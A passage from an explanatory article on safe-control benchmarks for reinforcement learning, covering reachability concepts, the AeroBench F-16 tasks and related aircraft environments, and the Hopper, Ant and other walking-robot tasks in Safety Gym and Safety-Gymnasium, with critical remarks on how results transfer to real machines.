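# Benchmark environments for safe control of aircraft and legged robots: what they test and how results transfer to real systems

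## Safe control: the basic ideas

Safe control is the part of control engineering that deals with keeping machines out of conditions they must never enter. An aircraft must not fly into the ground, and a legged robot must not fall or walk into an obstacle. Researchers compare safe control methods on benchmark environments, which are simulated tasks with fixed rules and scoring. In one task a simulated F-16 fighter flies close to the ground, and in others simple walking robots have to get past obstacles. It is harder to judge whether a good score carries over to a real aircraft or robot, and discussing that requires some vocabulary.

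### States, controllers and simulators

The *state* of a system is a list of numbers that suffices to describe it now and predict how it will move. For a cart on a rail, position and speed are enough. Aircraft need more: So and Fan (2023), in *Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a controller for an F-16 model whose state has 17 numbers. The *control input* is whatever the machine can set afresh at each instant, such as a motor torque, and it always has limits because motors do. The *dynamics* are the rule that turns the present state and input into the next state. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, write the rule as

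xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ, dₖ)

where k counts time steps, x is the state, u is the control input, and d is a disturbance that stands for wind, motor wear and any other error in the model.

A *controller* is a rule that computes the input from the state, u = π(x). Machine-learning researchers call it a *policy*. It can be a one-line formula or a large neural network.

A *simulator* is a program that computes the dynamics step by step. In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) describe it as an approximation of the real world, built from physical laws, numerical integration and simplifications that reduce computation. They consider a perfect copy impractical because friction, noise and sensor delay are too complicated to reproduce fully.

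Reinforcement learning trains a controller inside such a program by trial and error. The designer first writes a *reward*, a number for each step that is high when the machine does what the designer wants. An untrained controller acts more or less at random. The learning algorithm records which actions led to more reward, shifts the controller towards them, and repeats this over a great many simulated runs. The aim is the controller that maximizes

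J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(xₜ, uₜ) ]

Here E is the average over runs, r is the reward, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes early reward count for more than late reward. A crash lowers J only by the reward the machine would otherwise have collected, plus any penalty the designer has set for crashing, so a controller that crashes occasionally can still have a high J.

### States that are already lost

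The *unsafe set* is the set of states a controller must never enter, such as those with altitude below zero. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) defines a system as safe if it never enters the unsafe set when it starts from one of its permitted initial states. It is usually easy to check whether a machine is in the unsafe set now, but much harder to tell whether it is bound to end up there, as the example of a cart on a rail shows.

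Let the cart have position p and speed v, in metres and seconds, with a wall at p = 1. Its motor can speed it up or slow it down by at most 1 metre per second every second. The unsafe set is everything beyond the wall, p > 1. Under full braking a cart that approaches the wall at speed v takes v seconds to stop, at an average speed of v/2, so it covers a distance of v²/2. It can therefore stay clear of the wall only if

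p + v²/2 ≤ 1

(A cart that is standing still or rolling away from the wall needs only p ≤ 1.)

With the cart at p = 0.8 and v = 0.7, the stopping distance is 0.245, so position plus stopping distance is 1.045. The cart is still 20 centimetres short of the wall and has not violated the constraint. But even if it brakes as hard as it can, it reaches the wall 0.4 seconds later at a speed of 0.3, and gentler braking would make it hit at a higher speed. The highest speed from which it could have stopped in time at that position is √0.4, about 0.63. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) work through the same problem with the wall at zero and call such states inevitable collision states.

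A set of states is *control-invariant* if some controller, within the machine's input limits, can keep the state inside it forever. Many sets qualify, including the trivial set in which the cart is parked short of the wall. *The* control-invariant set is the largest one outside the unsafe set, also called the viability kernel or the maximal safe set. It contains every state from which some controller can avoid the unsafe set forever. For the cart, it is the region defined by the inequality above.

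The size of the set matters because small sets are easy to find but nearly useless. Hsu and colleagues remark that a robot that never moves is perfectly safe, but such a robot can do few tasks. For a fixed-wing aircraft, which cannot stop in flight, Hobbs and colleagues give circling in a safe place as the usual substitute.

School mechanics gives the whole control-invariant set for the cart, but nobody can write the set down for most real machines. A widely used numerical method, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, divides the state space into a grid, and the memory and computing time it needs grow exponentially with the number of state variables. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2021) puts the method's practical limit at about five variables, and the F-16 model has 17. This limit is a large part of why researchers turned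 to learning. It also makes results harder to interpret. When a simulated run starts from a random state and ends in a crash, it is hard to tell without the control-invariant set whether the controller was bad or no controller could have prevented the crash.

### Reaching a goal and staying there

The machine usually has to reach a goal as well as avoid unsafe states. In a *reach-avoid task*, it must reach a goal region without entering the unsafe set on the way. In a *stabilize-avoid task*, it must also stay in the goal region and never enter the unsafe set, even after it arrives.

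The cart example shows the difference between reach-avoid and stabilize-avoid problems. Suppose the goal region is the last 10 centimetres before the wall, from p = 0.9 to p = 1. The cart that starts at p = 0.8 and v = 0.7 cannot stop before the wall, but it enters the goal region before it crashes. This run succeeds as a reach-avoid problem and fails as a stabilize-avoid problem, because the cart reaches the goal but does not stay there safely. Li, Gong and Herbert (2025) point out in *Solving Reach- and Stabilize-Avoid Problems Using Discounted Reachability* that a reach-avoid solution guarantees nothing after arrival, so the machine may then leave the goal or break the safety constraint.

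The solvable starting states of a reach-avoid task are therefore not the same as the states that can both reach the goal and stay safe forever. The doomed cart is one counterexample, since it can reach the goal but cannot stay safe forever. Other states pass both tests but still fail the task. If the goal is behind the wall, at p = 2, a slow cart can drive to it or stay clear of the wall forever, but not both.

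So and Fan show how the choice of task changes a controller's behaviour. They take the same kind of cart, remove the wall, and set the goal at p = 1. The controller that minimizes the time of first arrival overshoots the goal and then oscillates across it indefinitely, while the controller that has to stabilize arrives later but stays. Formally, they require the distance between the state and the goal region to shrink to zero over time. An aircraft that has to hold a low altitude needs to stabilize in this way, and So and Fan pose their F-16 problem as a stabilize-avoid task.

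### A rule for every step, or a budget on average

There are two common ways of writing "stay safe" into a learning problem, and they ask for different things. The stricter one uses a function h that is positive inside the unsafe set and zero or negative outside it. For the cart, h = p − 1. In the form that *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses, the problem is then

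maximize E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(xₜ, uₜ) ] subject to h(xₜ) ≤ 0 for every t ≥ 0

A single violation, however brief, breaks this rule.

The other form is the *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP. In 2019 Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, called it the de facto standard for learning under constraints, and Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, built a later benchmark suite on it. The designer defines a cost c alongside the reward, for instance 1 for each step in the unsafe set and 0 for every other step, and sets a budget b for the expected total:

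maximize E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(xₜ, uₜ) ] subject to E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(xₜ, uₜ) ] ≤ b

If a controller completes nine out of ten runs without a violation and spends ten steps of the other run in the unsafe set, its average cost without discounting is exactly 1 per run. The controller therefore meets the constraint if the budget is 1, but it fails under the every-step rule.

A budget makes sense when harm adds up and a small amount is tolerable. In Safety-Gymnasium, for example, a robot incurs a cost each time it touches or moves a fragile vase. A budget doesn't suit an aircraft hitting the ground, because the first step into the unsafe set ends the flight.

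If the cost is never negative, a budget of zero forbids all violations, but this tends to work badly in training, as So and Fan explain. The usual method multiplies the cost by a weight and raises the weight as long as any violation remains. With a budget of zero, the weight can only increase, so the corrections to the controller grow and training becomes unstable.

A CMDP expresses the safety requirement as a budget, which someone can check. This is an advantage over the crudest approach, which is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for every violation. Ray and colleagues point out that a designer cannot check beforehand which penalty corresponds to the safety they want. If the penalty is too small, the controller learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too severe, the controller may learn nothing.

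Engineers also use a *chance constraint*, which requires that the probability of never entering the unsafe set be at least 1 − δ for some small δ. Hsu, Hu and Fisac think this suits a robot vacuum cleaner, where rare failures may be acceptable. They are warier of using it for cars, because a probabilistic assessment can miss dangerous events that are very unlikely. They also warn that a rule applied at every time step doesn't cover the time between steps, so a designer still has to make sure the system stays safe then.

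### Safety filters and the gap to the real machine

A *safety filter*, also called run-time assurance, is a module that changes a pilot's or controller's commands only when safety is at risk. A perfect filter for the cart would allow any command that kept the next state within p + v²/2 ≤ 1, and would brake otherwise. Where the control-invariant set is unknown, a filter can check whether a prepared backup maneuver would still keep the machine safe. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares three designs of this type. Two switch entirely to the backup, and the third makes the smallest correction that meets its safety conditions.

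The *sim-to-real gap* is the difference between how a controller behaves in simulation and how it behaves on the physical machine. Suppose the simulator assumes the cart's brakes deliver 1, but the real brakes deliver only 0.8. A cart at p = 0.8 with v = 0.6 is savable in the simulator, where it stops at 0.98, but not on the real rail, where it would not stop until 1.025. Training can make the gap worse because, as Aljalbout and colleagues note, a learned controller may do well in simulation by exploiting the simulator's errors.

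A common remedy is *domain randomization*, in which the designer trains the controller on many versions of the simulator, with randomly varied masses, friction or delays, so that it tolerates error in any one of them. He and Xu (2026), in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, trace the method to 2017 work by Tobin and colleagues on simulated images, which Peng and colleagues extended to dynamics a year later. They also cite a four-legged robot from 2018 for which randomizing the dynamics was not enough until the researchers also improved the simulator's model of the motors.

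### Why safety research relies on simulators

Simulation is useful partly because untrained controllers fall often, and simulated falls don't damage hardware. Aljalbout and colleagues add that simulation makes experiments repeatable, which is never fully possible on real hardware, and that current simulators can run thousands of robots at once, faster than real time. In work from 2022 described by He and Xu, thousands of simulated copies of ANYmal, a four-legged robot, learned to walk in under four minutes on flat ground and in about twenty on rough ground. The controller then worked on the physical robot.

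OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) was a set of environments and tools for measuring progress towards learning systems that respect safety constraints *while training*. Ray and colleagues, who wrote the accompanying paper, emphasized training because they expected it to shift from simulators to the real world. They thought some parts of the world, above all the interaction between people and AI systems, would prove too hard to simulate well. A system that learns by trial and error will sometimes try dangerous things, which is usually no cause for concern in a simulator but could cause real accidents outside one.

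Ray and colleagues concluded that the field needed a common way to measure *safe exploration*, meaning how much harm a system does while it is still learning. Researchers used different environments and scoring, which made their methods hard to compare. Safety Gym offered 18 benchmark environments and generated a new layout for each one at the start of every run, so that a controller could not succeed by memorizing a path. Ray and colleagues recommended reporting the average safety cost over all of training, along with the finished controller's reward and safety costs.

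Ji and colleagues repeated the forecast in 2023, but work on legged robots has so far largely moved in the opposite direction. He and Xu, writing in November 2026, still call simulation the cheapest source of experience in robotics and list safe failures among its advantages. When a controller learns entirely in a simulator, crashes during training use only computing time. The finished controller's behavior is what matters, and any test of it in the same simulator is subject to the simulator's errors.

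## How the F-16 simulation tasks are built

Several research groups test safe controllers on the same simulated F-16, called AeroBench. Heidlauf, Collins and colleagues presented it in *Verification Challenges in F-16 Ground Collision Avoidance and Other Automated Maneuvers* (2018) and released the code in MATLAB and Python. They wrote it for developers of verification tools, which try to prove that a controller meets a requirement or to find a case where it fails. Earlier verification work had often treated an aircraft as a single moving point, or assumed that it flies along arcs and straight lines. AeroBench also simulates how the aircraft rotates and how its autopilot responds.

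### The simulated aircraft

The F-16 model has 16 state variables. Thirteen describe the aircraft and its engine, each with its own equation of motion, and the other three belong to the autopilot.

| Group | State variables | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Velocity | airspeed, angle of attack, angle of sideslip | 3 |
| Orientation | roll, pitch, yaw | 3 |
| Rotation | roll rate, pitch rate, yaw rate | 3 |
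| Position | distance north, distance east, altitude | 3 |
| Engine | power, which lags behind the throttle | 1 |
| Autopilot | accumulated error in each of three commands | 3 |

The aerodynamic forces on the aircraft depend on the angle of attack, which is the vertical angle between the nose and the oncoming air, and the angle of sideslip, which is the horizontal one. Engineers put an aircraft or a scale model in a wind tunnel, measure lift, drag and turning moments at many angles, and store the results in tables. The simulator interpolates between the nearest table entries instead of computing the forces from the aircraft's shape.

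AeroBench calls this version the Stevens model, after a textbook author. It also offers the Morelli model, which replaces the tables with polynomials fitted to the same data. The choice matters for verification because many mathematical methods handle the kinks in interpolated tables badly. AeroBench's engine model adds more kinks because it behaves differently above 70% throttle, where the afterburner comes on. TensorAeroSpace's *F-16 Fighting Falcon*, a separate Python model of the aircraft's up-and-down motion, smooths its tables with cubic splines.

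The model assumes a flat earth. It doesn't simulate sensors or actuators, so the controller reads the exact state and the control surfaces move to their commanded positions without delay. The flat-earth assumption has little effect on a recovery that lasts a few seconds, but late sensor readings or slow control surfaces could affect it. Heidlauf and colleagues list sensor and actuator models as possible improvements.

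### The autopilot underneath

The F-16's designers made it slightly unstable so that it would maneuver better. Without correction, it would oscillate more and more widely when away from *trim*, the steady condition in which all forces and moments balance. The pilot's stick therefore sends requests to a computer, which works out how to move the control surfaces.

AeroBench has two layers of control. The outer layer takes the place of the pilot and commands an upward acceleration, a roll rate, and a combined value for sideways acceleration and yaw rate. This last value stays at zero in all the standard maneuvers. The inner layer moves the elevator, ailerons and rudder to carry out these commands. The throttle command bypasses the inner layer.

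The inner layer is a linear-quadratic regulator, a standard design that sets the control surfaces by the rule u = −Kx. Here x is the deviation from trim, u is the movement of the surfaces, and K is the matrix that minimizes

∫ (xᵀQx + uᵀRu) dt

The weights in Q penalize deviation, and those in R penalize large control movements. Heidlauf and colleagues tuned both to give the response that F-16 pilots typically expect. The three extra state variables add up the error in each command over time, so a small persistent error eventually produces a correction large enough to remove it.

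This tuning is for one trim point. The true equations are nonlinear, so a K that works well at one speed and altitude works less well at others. Designers usually compute K for many flight conditions and interpolate between the values in flight, which is called gain scheduling. Heidlauf and colleagues left it out for simplicity. If the simulated F-16 responds badly in a fast dive, the cause may be this simplified autopilot, and a real F-16 would not necessarily respond the same way.

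### Three levels of difficulty

The easiest level simulates only airspeed and engine power and holds everything else constant. A simple controller sets the throttle in proportion to the difference between the current and target speeds, and the aircraft passes if it gets within 5% of the target in 60 seconds. In the first of eight cases, it starts at 10,000 ft and 1,000 ft per second, with a target between 1,200 and 1,220 ft per second. The last case allows any altitude from 5,000 to 30,000 ft and any starting and target speeds from 1,000 to 2,000 ft per second. Heidlauf and colleagues expect simulation to expose some violations, but they doubt that sampling values from such ranges can show that there are none.

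The middle level has seven variables and covers up-and-down motion without roll or yaw. An altitude-hold controller steers the aircraft to a set height, and the load factor must stay between −2 and 9 g. Outside that range the airframe may need a long inspection. Too much positive load can also make the pilot pass out by draining blood from the brain, and too much negative load forces blood into the head and eyes. Because people and aircraft tolerate positive load better, F-16 pilots roll upside down and pull back on the stick to descend quickly. The altitude-hold controller cannot roll the aircraft, so it pushes the nose down. In one example from Heidlauf and colleagues, the load factor drops below −2 g after half a second.

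The hardest level uses all 16 variables and simulates a recovery from a dive. After a short delay, the outer layer rolls the aircraft until its wings are level, pulls up at 5 g until the nose is above the horizon, and returns control to the pilot. In the Python code, which *Adaptation of F16 model* copies into another software library, one function triggers the move to the next phase and another supplies the commands for the current phase. The aircraft passes if its altitude never falls below zero. The task also checks that the state stays within the limits where the model is valid.

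Most of the cases designed for this level start at 3,600 ft and 540 ft per second, with the aircraft banked at 45 degrees and its nose 72 degrees below the horizon. It is losing more than 500 ft per second and would hit the ground in about seven seconds. At constant speed V, a 5-g pull-up from that angle loses roughly

(V²/g) · ln[(5 − cos 72°) / (5 − 1)] ≈ 1,440 ft

That leaves about 2,160 ft, or four seconds, for the delay and the roll. The margin is smaller if the aircraft gains speed in the dive.

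Other cases change the aircraft itself. Some move its centre of gravity by up to 5% or 25% of the normal value. Others vary the six aerodynamic coefficients, three for forces and three for moments, by up to 40% or 45%. The last case varies only the moment coefficients, by up to 55%. Heidlauf and colleagues include these changes because the coefficients are approximations and depend on what the aircraft is carrying. A recovery that works throughout these ranges can tolerate considerable error in the aerodynamics, but the cases do not cover sensor delay or slow control surfaces.

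The benchmark has no rule for when a recovery should begin. Heidlauf and colleagues suggest finding one as an additional challenge, by mapping the boundary, in all 16 variables, between states from which the recovery succeeds and states from which it fails. A warning system could then start the maneuver just before the aircraft crossed that boundary. The states from which the recovery succeeds are probably only part of the control-invariant set, since a different maneuver might recover the aircraft from some states where this one fails.

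The hardest level is inspired by Auto GCAS, the collision-avoidance system on operational F-16s, but Heidlauf and colleagues state that their code and recovery logic are unrelated to the real system's code or methods. Neither a failure in AeroBench nor a proof about it is therefore evidence of whether Auto GCAS works.

### Learning to control the throttle

A task built on AeroBench can involve only a small part of the aircraft. In *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control*, Beirami and Islam (2026) trained a throttle controller on the two-variable engine model. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how much each update changes the controller.

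They wrote the requirement in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how a quantity behaves over time. In the standard version, airspeed V must stay within 5% of the target V* throughout the last 10 seconds of a 60-second run. The logic also assigns each run a margin, called its robustness:

ρ = min over the last 10 s of (0.05 − |V − V*| / V*)

If the target is 500 ft per second and the worst speed in those 10 seconds is 490, the error is 2% and ρ is 0.03. A negative ρ means the run violated the requirement.

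Beirami and Islam then added a safety filter. It predicts the next airspeed ten times a second with a linear formula and puts an error band around the prediction. They set the band's width by conformal prediction, measuring the formula's errors on separate data and choosing a width that covered 70% of them. The filter predicts six steps ahead and favours throttle settings that would meet the requirement even in the worst case within the band.

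The experiment compared the plain controller, the same controller with a simple limit on how fast the throttle can change, and the same controller with the conformal filter. Each had 20 runs at each of four stress levels. All three passed every run at the two easiest levels. The hardest level switched from the Stevens to the Morelli aerodynamics, capped the throttle, added noise and delay, changed the target speed partway through, and narrowed the permitted error to 2%. At that level, the plain controller passed 12 of its 20 runs, the rate-limited one 15, and the filtered one 19.

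The filter's advantage over the plain controller is unlikely to be chance, but 20 runs are too few to distinguish 19 passes from 15 with any confidence. Beirami and Islam describe the result as a strong probabilistic safety guarantee, which is hard to reconcile with a band designed to miss 30% of prediction errors even in normal conditions. The model also keeps altitude fixed, so the experiment tests speed control and no run can end in a crash.

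### A corridor close to the ground

So and Fan used the full aircraft for their stabilize-avoid task. They removed the recovery logic and used a learned controller as the outer layer. Every 0.05 seconds, it sets the throttle and the three commands to the inner layer. AeroBench's inner layer still moves the control surfaces, so the outer layer does not have to learn to keep an unstable aircraft steady.

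The task has 17 state variables because So and Fan added a flag to AeroBench's 16 to record whether the model is still valid. If the angle of attack or sideslip goes beyond the wind-tunnel data, or the pitch goes past vertical, the flag changes to zero and the simulation stops. Some of AeroBench's own recovery cases fall outside these limits, including dives with a pitch of −108 degrees.

The aircraft must stay inside a corridor that runs north, 200 ft to either side of its centre line and from the ground up to 1,000 ft. The goal is to settle at an altitude between 50 and 150 ft. So and Fan describe the unsafe set with a function h that is positive inside it. For altitude z and distance east e, both in feet, the two parts that define the corridor are

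h₁ = max(−z, z − 1000) / 200

h₂ = max(−200 − e, e − 200) / 50

Three more parts cover the limits on the two air angles and the pitch. The value of h is the largest of the five parts. An aircraft at 20 ft altitude and 190 ft east has h₁ = −0.1 and h₂ = −0.2. If the other three parts are below −0.1, h is −0.1 and the aircraft is currently safe. The divisors put feet and radians on comparable scales, so the learning algorithm can treat all five limits as one number.

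The corridor is narrow for a fast jet. At 540 ft per second, a level turn at 9 g has a radius of about 1,000 ft. An aircraft on the centre line heading more than about 37 degrees away from north would leave the corridor even with such a turn. For this task, So and Fan do not know the control-invariant set, and they draw starting states at random from a rough box. Their controller stayed safe in 82% of runs, and some of the other runs may have started in states from which no controller could have stayed safe.

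The corridor task also omits two of AeroBench's concerns, load factor and variation in the aircraft. The controller may command an upward acceleration anywhere from −10 to 15 g, and the unsafe set contains no load limit, so a run can count as safe even if it would injure the pilot or damage the aircraft. Every run uses the same centre of gravity and aerodynamic coefficients. So and Fan acknowledge that their method does not account for model error, and that such error may compromise safety.

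Their laboratory, MIT-REALM, has released the aircraft model as a package called jax-f16 and credits AeroBench as the original implementation. It has also released the training code, but its worked example uses the cart on a rail instead of the F-16.

### A goal outside the corridor

A year later So, Ge and Fan (2024), in *Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning*, turned the corridor into a reach-avoid task called FixedWing. The aircraft no longer has to settle at a low altitude. Among the controllers that reach the goal safely, the best is the one with the lowest total cost, where the cost of each step is

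c = 4 · ‖u / [1, 25, 25, 25]‖²

The formula divides the four control values by the four numbers in brackets, squares the results, adds them, and multiplies the sum by four. This penalizes large control inputs, so a controller that reaches the goal with smaller ones scores better.

The published definition of FixedWing is inconsistent. So and colleagues state that it has the same unsafe set as the 2023 task, in which the unsafe region begins 200 ft east of the centre line. But they define the goal as the region between 1,975 and 2,025 ft east. An aircraft that starts inside the corridor would have to enter the unsafe region to get there, so every run that reached the goal would count as unsafe. Yet they report that their method had the highest success rate on every benchmark in one comparison, including FixedWing, which could not happen if success were impossible.

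Either the goal or the unsafe set must have been different in the experiments. The simplest explanation is that "east" should read "north". The goal would then be a slice of the corridor 50 ft deep and about 2,000 ft ahead of the origin, which makes sense for a corridor that runs north. But the formula and the text both use the eastward coordinate, and nothing else in the paper shows which axis was intended. Anyone who rebuilds FixedWing from the written description has to choose one, and their scores may not be comparable with the published ones.

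FixedWing, like the corridor task, has no randomness in its dynamics. So and colleagues note that their theory requires deterministic dynamics, which rules out domain randomization.

### Finding the way with distance sensors

In the corridor task, the controller knows its exact position. *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025) presents Tunnel, an environment in which the controller can instead rely on simulated distance sensors. Tunnel combines AeroBench's 13 equations with Gymnasium, a standard Python interface for reinforcement learning, in fewer than 300 lines of code. Search, a US Air Force test pilot, wanted researchers and military planners to be able to modify it in days.

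The aircraft has to fly about 1.5 nautical miles north through a tunnel four wingspans (roughly 130 ft) wide and high. The tunnel is about a third as wide as So and Fan's corridor, and touching a wall ends the run. By default, sensors measure the distance to the wall every 3 degrees, up to 45 degrees from the nose in each direction. The controller can also receive the aircraft's state, and it operates the stick, rudder and throttle.

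Search spent a week comparing training methods. He first penalized the controller for straying from the centre of the tunnel, then switched to rewards for passing a series of markers, each worth more than the last. He expected a recurrent neural network, which remembers earlier readings, to do better than an ordinary one. Both sometimes got through the tunnel with a sparse grid of nine sensors, but neither did so reliably, and he saw no significant difference between them. Adding the aircraft's state to the sensor readings made the results worse.

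A hand-written controller flew the tunnel reliably. It sets the upward acceleration N and the roll rate P from the aircraft's vertical and sideways distances from the centre, E_y and E_x, and from the change in each since the previous step:

N = −0.002 E_y − 0.2 ΔE_y

P = −0.001 E_x − 0.1 ΔE_x

The hand-written formulas use the exact distance from the centre line, while the learned controllers had to work from sensor readings, so the comparison is not fair. Search also reports each method's result only as success, failure or "marginal", without a count of runs. Still, his results show that the simulated aircraft is well able to do the task, so the failures came from the training or the sensor inputs. He recommends the simplest method that works reliably.

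Engineers at Turkish Aerospace also used simulated distance sensors, but with a different aircraft. In *An Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Reinforcement Learning*, Sevgili, Cilan and colleagues (2026) trained a controller for the company's jet trainer, the Hurjet, using the aircraft's own flight model and real terrain data from a digital elevation map. A grid of simulated laser beams measures the terrain ahead, and three more beams point at the ground below. The controller commands the ailerons and elevator.

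To find useful starting states, Sevgili and colleagues searched the map for positions and attitudes from which the aircraft was on course to hit terrain 750 to 2,000 metres away. The controller loses 250 points for a collision, as many as it can earn for a perfect performance. It loses another 250 if the load factor falls below −2 g, the same lower limit as in AeroBench, but Sevgili and colleagues describe no penalty for exceeding an upper limit. Both are fixed penalties of the kind that Ray and colleagues criticized. The controller earns points for level flight only when the beams detect no collision within the next 10 seconds.

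The controller's performance depended heavily on the number of beams. With a single beam, it could detect an obstacle straight ahead but could not tell where to escape. A 3 by 5 grid worked better, and a 5 by 5 grid was not significantly better than that. The best version used 16 by 16 beams and a convolutional network, a neural network designed for images, to condense the 256 readings. Adding a memory component to that network did not help.

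Sevgili and colleagues conclude that AI significantly improves ground-collision avoidance. Their evidence is graphs from one rescue and the favourable opinion of the company's own experts. They give no success rate and no comparison with a conventional system, so readers cannot tell how often the controller would fail. The Hurjet study has more realistic terrain than any of the F-16 tasks, but AeroBench provides published starting states and explicit pass-fail limits that other researchers can use to check a result.

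## How the walking-robot simulation tasks are built

The walking tasks use a handful of simple simulated robots that do not copy any particular machine, unlike the F-16 tasks, which share one aircraft model based on wind-tunnel measurements. Researchers first used these robots to test whether a learning algorithm could learn to run when rewarded for moving forward. To turn running into a safety test, benchmark designers add a rule that limits the robot's posture or speed, or keeps it out of certain places.

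### The simulated bodies

Four bodies appear again and again. In their standard versions they look like this:

| Body | Build | Movement | Joint torques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | torso on a single leg with thigh, lower leg and foot | vertical plane only | 3 |
| HalfCheetah | long torso with one front leg and one hind leg | vertical plane only | 6 |
| Ant | torso with four legs, two hinges in each | three dimensions | 8 |
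| Humanoid | torso with two arms and two legs | three dimensions | 17 |

The walking-robot tasks come from MuJoCo, a physics simulator that Emanuel Todorov, Tom Erez and Yuval Tassa presented in 2012. Other simulators have their own copies of these tasks. For example, So and Fan ran their Hopper task in Brax, which can simulate many robots at once on a graphics card.

At every step, the controller outputs one number per joint, which the simulator converts into a torque. The controller then receives the robot's state. The Hopper used by So and Fan has 12 state variables: the torso's horizontal position, height and tilt, the angles of the three joints, and the rate of change of each of these six quantities. The standard Hopper omits the horizontal position, which isn't needed for running forward, but So and Fan include it because their robot has to stop at a particular place.

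Walking depends on the contact between foot and floor. When a foot touches down, MuJoCo computes one force that pushes foot and floor apart and another, friction, that resists sliding. Friction cannot exceed a fixed multiple of the first force, so the foot slips if the leg pushes sideways harder than that. The contact is slightly soft, so a foot can sink a little into the floor before the first force stops it. In the standard tasks, the floor is flat and has the same friction everywhere.

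Contact forces start and stop abruptly as the feet land and lift off. So and Fan describe the resulting Hopper model as non-differentiable, which causes the same difficulty for mathematical methods as the kinks in the F-16's lookup tables. Reinforcement learning avoids this difficulty because it needs only the outcome of each step.

### Differences from a physical robot

A simulated motor of this kind immediately delivers exactly the torque the controller commands. A real motor takes time to respond, loses torque to gear friction, and has less torque available at high speed. Domain randomization alone did not make up for such differences on the 2018 four-legged robot that He and Xu describe.

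The standard observations are also exact and immediate. The version of Ant that Ji and colleagues built for Safety-Gymnasium is somewhat closer to a real machine, because some of the 40 numbers it supplies about the robot's own body come from a simulated accelerometer, gyroscope and magnetometer, which a real robot could carry. But the 40 also include the body's velocity in three directions and the torso's height. A real legged robot usually has to estimate both from other sensors, and the estimates can be wrong when a foot slips.

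So and colleagues tested one kind of disturbance, random noise added to the controller's output, but only on a pendulum and not on either of their walking robots.

Hopper and HalfCheetah are also limited to motion in one vertical plane, so they cannot fall sideways, turn, or drift off course. Results on these two bodies therefore provide no evidence about sideways balance, which is a large part of walking for a physical robot. Ant and Humanoid move in three dimensions.

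### Limits on posture

So and Fan's Hopper task is a stabilize-avoid task, like their F-16 corridor. The torso must stay at a height of at least 0.7 and tilt by no more than 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees, in either direction. Meanwhile the robot has to bring its torso to a horizontal position between 2.8 and 3.0 and keep it there. With p_x for horizontal position, p_z for height and θ for tilt, the safety function and the distance to the goal are

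h = max(0.7 − p_z, |θ| − 0.2)

l = max(|p_x − 2.9| − 0.1, 0)

A Hopper with its torso at a height of 1.0 and a tilt of 0.15 has h = −0.05, so it is currently safe. But if it is tipping over at 1 radian per second, it will reach the limit in 0.05 seconds unless the controller slows the fall. Brax advances this task in steps of 0.008 seconds, so the controller has about six steps to act. As with the F-16, the control-invariant set is unknown, so six steps may not be enough, and some of the random starting states may lead to a violation whatever the controller does.

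The position requirement makes this task quite different from the ordinary Hopper task, in which the robot learns one hopping cycle and keeps repeating it. Here a robot that starts at p_x = 1 has to hop forward and brake, and one that starts at p_x = 4 has to hop backward. The goal restricts only the torso's horizontal position, so a Hopper could satisfy it while hopping in place.

Both posture limits are the simulator's default settings. In the ordinary running task, the run ends when the Hopper crosses either limit, because it has in effect fallen. So and Fan turned this stopping rule into a safety requirement, which is convenient and easy to reproduce, but the limits are not based on an analysis of what would damage a robot or injure somebody nearby.

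### Limits on speed

Safety-Gymnasium has speed-limit versions of all four bodies, plus a two-legged walker that moves in a plane and a swimming robot. The reward grows as the robot moves faster. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Velocity* page, the robot also incurs a cost of 1 for every step in which its speed v is above a threshold. For bodies that move in three dimensions, speed combines both horizontal directions:

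v = √(v_x² + v_y²)

For bodies that move in a plane, the speed limit applies only to |v_x|. The swimmer's limit also applies only to v_x, because the swimmer has to wriggle from side to side to move forward.

To set each threshold, the benchmark's designers trained a controller with ordinary PPO, which has no safety rule, for a million steps. They then took half of the highest speed that it reached. The thresholds changed between the first version of the tasks, v0, and the second, v1:

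| Body | Threshold in v0 (m/s) | Threshold in v1 (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.373 | 0.740 |
| HalfCheetah | 2.880 | 3.210 |
| Ant | 2.575 | 2.622 |
| Humanoid | 2.348 | 1.415 |

A Hopper moving at 0.5 m/s breaks the speed rule only in v0, while a Humanoid moving at 2 m/s breaks it only in v1. Costs from the two versions are therefore not comparable, at least for these two robots.

The method guarantees that the speed limit conflicts with the reward, because a robot that runs as fast as it can will break the limit. This conflict is useful in a benchmark, but the limit depends on how well one algorithm did in a million steps, and a better algorithm would have produced a higher limit for the same robot. The method does not base the limit on a speed at which the robot would lose control or hurt someone.

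A cost budget suits these tasks because a robot that exceeds the speed limit can slow down and stop incurring cost. The cost does not cover falls, so a Hopper that topples slowly incurs none.

### Hazard zones and obstacles

OpenAI's Safety Gym had three robots, which moved around a floor with things to avoid. Point slid across the floor, Car had two driven wheels, and Doggo had four legs. The tasks were to reach a series of goal positions, press a series of buttons, or push a box to a goal.

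Ji and colleagues kept all three robots when they built Safety-Gymnasium. One reason for the new suite was practical: Safety Gym depended on a software link to MuJoCo that nobody had maintained since 2021. They also added Ant and a model racing car, and corrected Point and Car, which had tended to oscillate. Their robots have to deal with five kinds of constraint:

- *Hazards* are areas of floor that cost the robot something when it enters them.
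- *Pillars* are large cylinders that it must not touch.
- *Vases* are fragile objects that it must not touch or move.
- *Gremlins* are objects that move around by themselves.
- *Sigwalls* mark a boundary that it must not cross from the inside.

The sigwalls belong to a task called Circle, which shows how a designer can set the reward against the safety rule. The robot earns

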